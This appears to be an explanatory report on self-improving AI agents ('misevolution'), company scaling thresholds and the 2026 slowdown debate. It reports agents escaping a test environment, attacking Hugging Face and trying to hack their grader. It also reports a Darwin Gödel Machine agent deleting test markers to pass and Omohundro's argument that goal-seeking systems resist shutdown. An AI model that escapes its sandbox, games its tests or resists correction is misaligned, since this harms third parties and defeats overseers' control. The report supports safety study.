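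**Workflow.** A system called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a coding agent's workflow. It started with a single call to the model and ended with three separate attempts, followed by a step that settled on one answer. This looks harmless, but refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the last step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful. Simple arithmetic may explain much of the fall. If each attempt refuses independently 36.3% of the time, the chance that all three refuse is

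0.363³ ≈ 0.048

or 4.8%. In practice, attempts at the same request tend to agree, so there is probably another cause as well.

Shao and colleagues then tried some simple remedies. They gave a self-trained model a short round of safety training, told agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, told them to refuse unsafe projects, and added a safety reminder to the last step of the workflow.

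| Route | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe answers from a model with 7 billion weights | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Responses that followed past success at someone's expense | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools | Refusals of malicious projects by Qwen3-235B | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |
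| Workflow | Refusals of requests for harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The instruction to refuse unsafe projects helped most, though the agent still accepted almost a third of them. When the agent was asked for harmful code, the remedies recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Shao and colleagues also propose scanning each new tool for faults and checking it again before reuse, but they didn't test this.

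All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The experiments show that misevolution can happen by every route, but not how common it is in products people use. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) examines misevolution in agents that write their own skills. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the risks for robots, where a fault in an agent's memory or skills can cause physical harm.

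### From small faults to catastrophe

An agent that gives too many refunds costs a company some money. A catastrophe from self-improvement would require more to go wrong, and researchers have observed only some of the necessary steps.

An assistant could gain a dangerous ability after its developer has tested it. Researchers have seen agents gain abilities without a new model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, more than doubled its score on software problems while its model stayed frozen. Suppose a developer releases a model because tests show it can't break into well-defended networks. If users' agents keep improving their scaffolds and share the results, the same model might be able to do it six months later, with no new release to prompt another test. This scenario is hypothetical. Testing with the best available scaffold reduces the risk, but it doesn't cover scaffolds written later.

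A harmful skill could also spread from one assistant to many others, although such an outbreak is still hypothetical. People already share about two million skills, and Shao and colleagues' agents accepted nearly all the malicious projects they saw. Suppose every assistant that has a bad skill offers it to three others. If the recipients accept it 93% of the time, each copy leads to 2.8 more, and the tenth round of sharing alone reaches more than 28,000 assistants. If an instruction to refuse unsafe code lowers acceptance to 31%, each copy leads to only 0.93 more, and the skill eventually dies out. A check too weak to protect one assistant could therefore still stop an outbreak. However, most assistants run on a small number of models, and code that gets past one copy of a model will probably get past the rest.

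The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a more general reason for concern in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). A system that pursues a goal will favour plans that achieve more of it. For almost any goal, improving itself is a useful step, because a more capable version would achieve more. The same reasoning applies to acquiring money and computing power, avoiding being switched off, and preventing anyone from changing the goal. Omohundro's example was a robot built only to play chess, which would have reason to do all of these things unless its designers took care to prevent it.

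The argument applies best to a system with a lasting goal and enough foresight to see how self-improvement would help. An assistant with an hour to file some receipts gains little from redesigning itself. The argument applies less well to current models, which pursue their goals inconsistently. Misevolution differs from what Omohundro predicted. He expected an ideal agent to protect its goals whenever it rewrote itself, but the agents in Shao and colleagues' experiments lost their caution by accident.

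There is better evidence that agents pursue a goal by means that nobody authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The takeover is his extrapolation from the attack. He doesn't describe any attempt by the agents to improve themselves.

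Finally, successor models could arrive faster than people can check them. Suppose a thorough check takes eight weeks and a new model arrives every three. Two more models will exist before the check is finished, and the unchecked model may have helped to build both. A flaw could then spread through the training data or code that each model writes for the next.

Progress at Anthropic has already sped up, to about twice its earlier rate by METR's estimate. Scripps News reports that METR found no shortage of data or computing power slowing it down. Models are also getting harder to check. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September 2026 that monitoring models' written reasoning was becoming less useful. Advanced models can manipulate this text, and they can complete some complicated tasks without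 writing any. But people still direct the research, and a chain of models that passes on a dangerous flaw remains hypothetical.

### Checking and limiting changes

The simplest precaution is to log every change and keep a copy of each earlier version. This lets an owner undo a harmful change, but only after noticing it. The customer-service agent's bad habit began with a high rating, so an owner who looked only at ratings might have thought the agent was improving. Restoring an earlier version also doesn't recover money the agent has paid out, or remove a skill from other assistants that have copied it.

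Testing the assistant again after each change would catch more problems, but it is expensive. Testing each version of the Darwin Gödel Machine cost roughly $350. At that price, testing an assistant that saved one skill a day would cost more than $10,000 a month, though cheaper models would reduce the cost. Small tests also miss rare faults. If an assistant misbehaves in 1% of its jobs, a test of 100 jobs has a 37% chance of finding nothing wrong.

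A gradual decline is even easier to miss. If each change lowers the refusal rate by half a percentage point, a test that compares the new version with the previous one probably won't detect it, but after 40 changes the rate will have fallen by 20 points. It's therefore better to compare each version with the one the developer originally tested.

A developer should prevent the assistant from editing its permission checks, logs and tests, because one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved its score by deleting the markers that a test relied on. But such limits stop only actions that break a rule, and an agent with permission to give refunds can give far too many without breaking one.

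Another approach is to let an assistant change its scaffold but not its weights. The advantage is that a person can read a new skill or memory, compare it with last week's version and delete it. Nobody can read a retrained model in the same way. But a readable change can still have effects that nobody expects. AFlow's final workflow was simple, yet few reviewers would have guessed that it would nearly eliminate refusals. SE-Agent's strategies were about repairing software, but they made the agent more likely to write harmful programs. Reading the files therefore doesn't replace testing what the assistant does with them. An active assistant may also write more skills and memories than its owner has time to read.

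### Company thresholds

For successor models, the main safeguards are policies that AI companies write for themselves. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company built that first policy on "if-then" commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. The company also promised to stop training if it couldn't be sure a model was safe.

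Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said there was little sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now includes recommendations for the whole industry, with a list of abilities that call for stronger safeguards.

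Rodriguez describes one of Anthropic's thresholds as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market launch, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic's report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report is about a single model and the announcement is about where the research is heading.

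It is hard to tell when a company crosses this threshold, because a change of pace becomes clear only after several models. According to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra had already concluded from its report that Anthropic appeared to be past it. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted it had sometimes been slow to notice acceleration and might be again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Using expected progress, as Anthropic did in November, is a sensible way to reduce the delay.

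The larger weakness is that the company sets the threshold, judges the evidence and decides what to do next. Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own framework, and the company released it with additional restrictions. Pachocki wants governments to make such frameworks mandatory and outside auditors to help enforce them.

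### Whether to stop, slow down or carry on

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues, then at Hugging Face, argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that developers shouldn't build the most autonomous agents. They rank agents by how much control people hand over. At the top is an agent that can write and run new code without human constraints. They argue that the risks to people grow with each step up, because an error can do more damage when nobody can catch it. They cite a 1980 incident in which American computers wrongly reported a large Soviet missile attack, and people discovered the mistake by checking other sources.

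Mitchell and her colleagues don't object to agents that leave people in control. They might accept an assistant that writes its own skills if its user approved the skills and could overrule it. But approvals take time, so users have a reason to switch them off. As users remove the approvals, the assistant could gradually become one that Mitchell and her colleagues think nobody should build.

The leaders of the main AI companies want to keep building, but in September 2026 several called for a slower pace. Pachocki wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also argued that the best reason to train smarter models quickly was to build defences against dangerous AI, an argument Kahn considers circular. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, then resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei,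 signed a petition asking the US government to help slow the automation of AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because of how fast AI was now helping to build AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He believes an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

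Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the leaders of the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They had different ideas about how to achieve it. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI accepted the proposal for evaluators, while Elon Musk of xAI wanted competitors to review each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favoured an industry body that would test models and could coordinate a slowdown. The Business Times' *Anthropic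 CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that he thought the details of Amodei's plan still needed work. It was also unclear whether competition law would let companies agree to slow down.

President Trump rejected the call, dismissing the fears as "a hoax" and arguing that the United States had to stay ahead of China, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also considers the risks overblown. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, suspected that the leading companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. He said he would support any company that slowed down because its own models were frightening, but that it didn't need anyone's permission to do so.

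Others objected to parts of the plan. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluations but didn't want the leading labs to negotiate limits among themselves, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). George Kurtz of the security company CrowdStrike pointed out that models already available to the public can behave dangerously, so a slowdown wouldn't remove the threat.

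Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone. But if its competitors carry on, the world gains little time and the company loses its lead, which is why Amodei wants coordination. The suspicion about motives is reasonable, since limits could protect the companies already ahead, but it doesn't show that the risks are exaggerated. Dorsey addresses this suspicion by keeping outside checks and rejecting limits that the leading labs set for themselves. The disagreement about China is harder to resolve because it depends on whether the two governments could verify an agreement.

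In November, Amodei's follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic would now wait 14 days after training a new leading model before using it to improve later ones, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which it says helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

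Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait per generation hopelessly inadequate and thinks the race should stop altogether. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations of self-improvement to reach the critical level. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, far less than the year or two Amodei wants. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

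Even these figures are upper limits, because the previous model can continue the research during each wait. A waiting period has more effect if new generations begin arriving very quickly. A 14-day wait before each model can help build the next would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait at most four.
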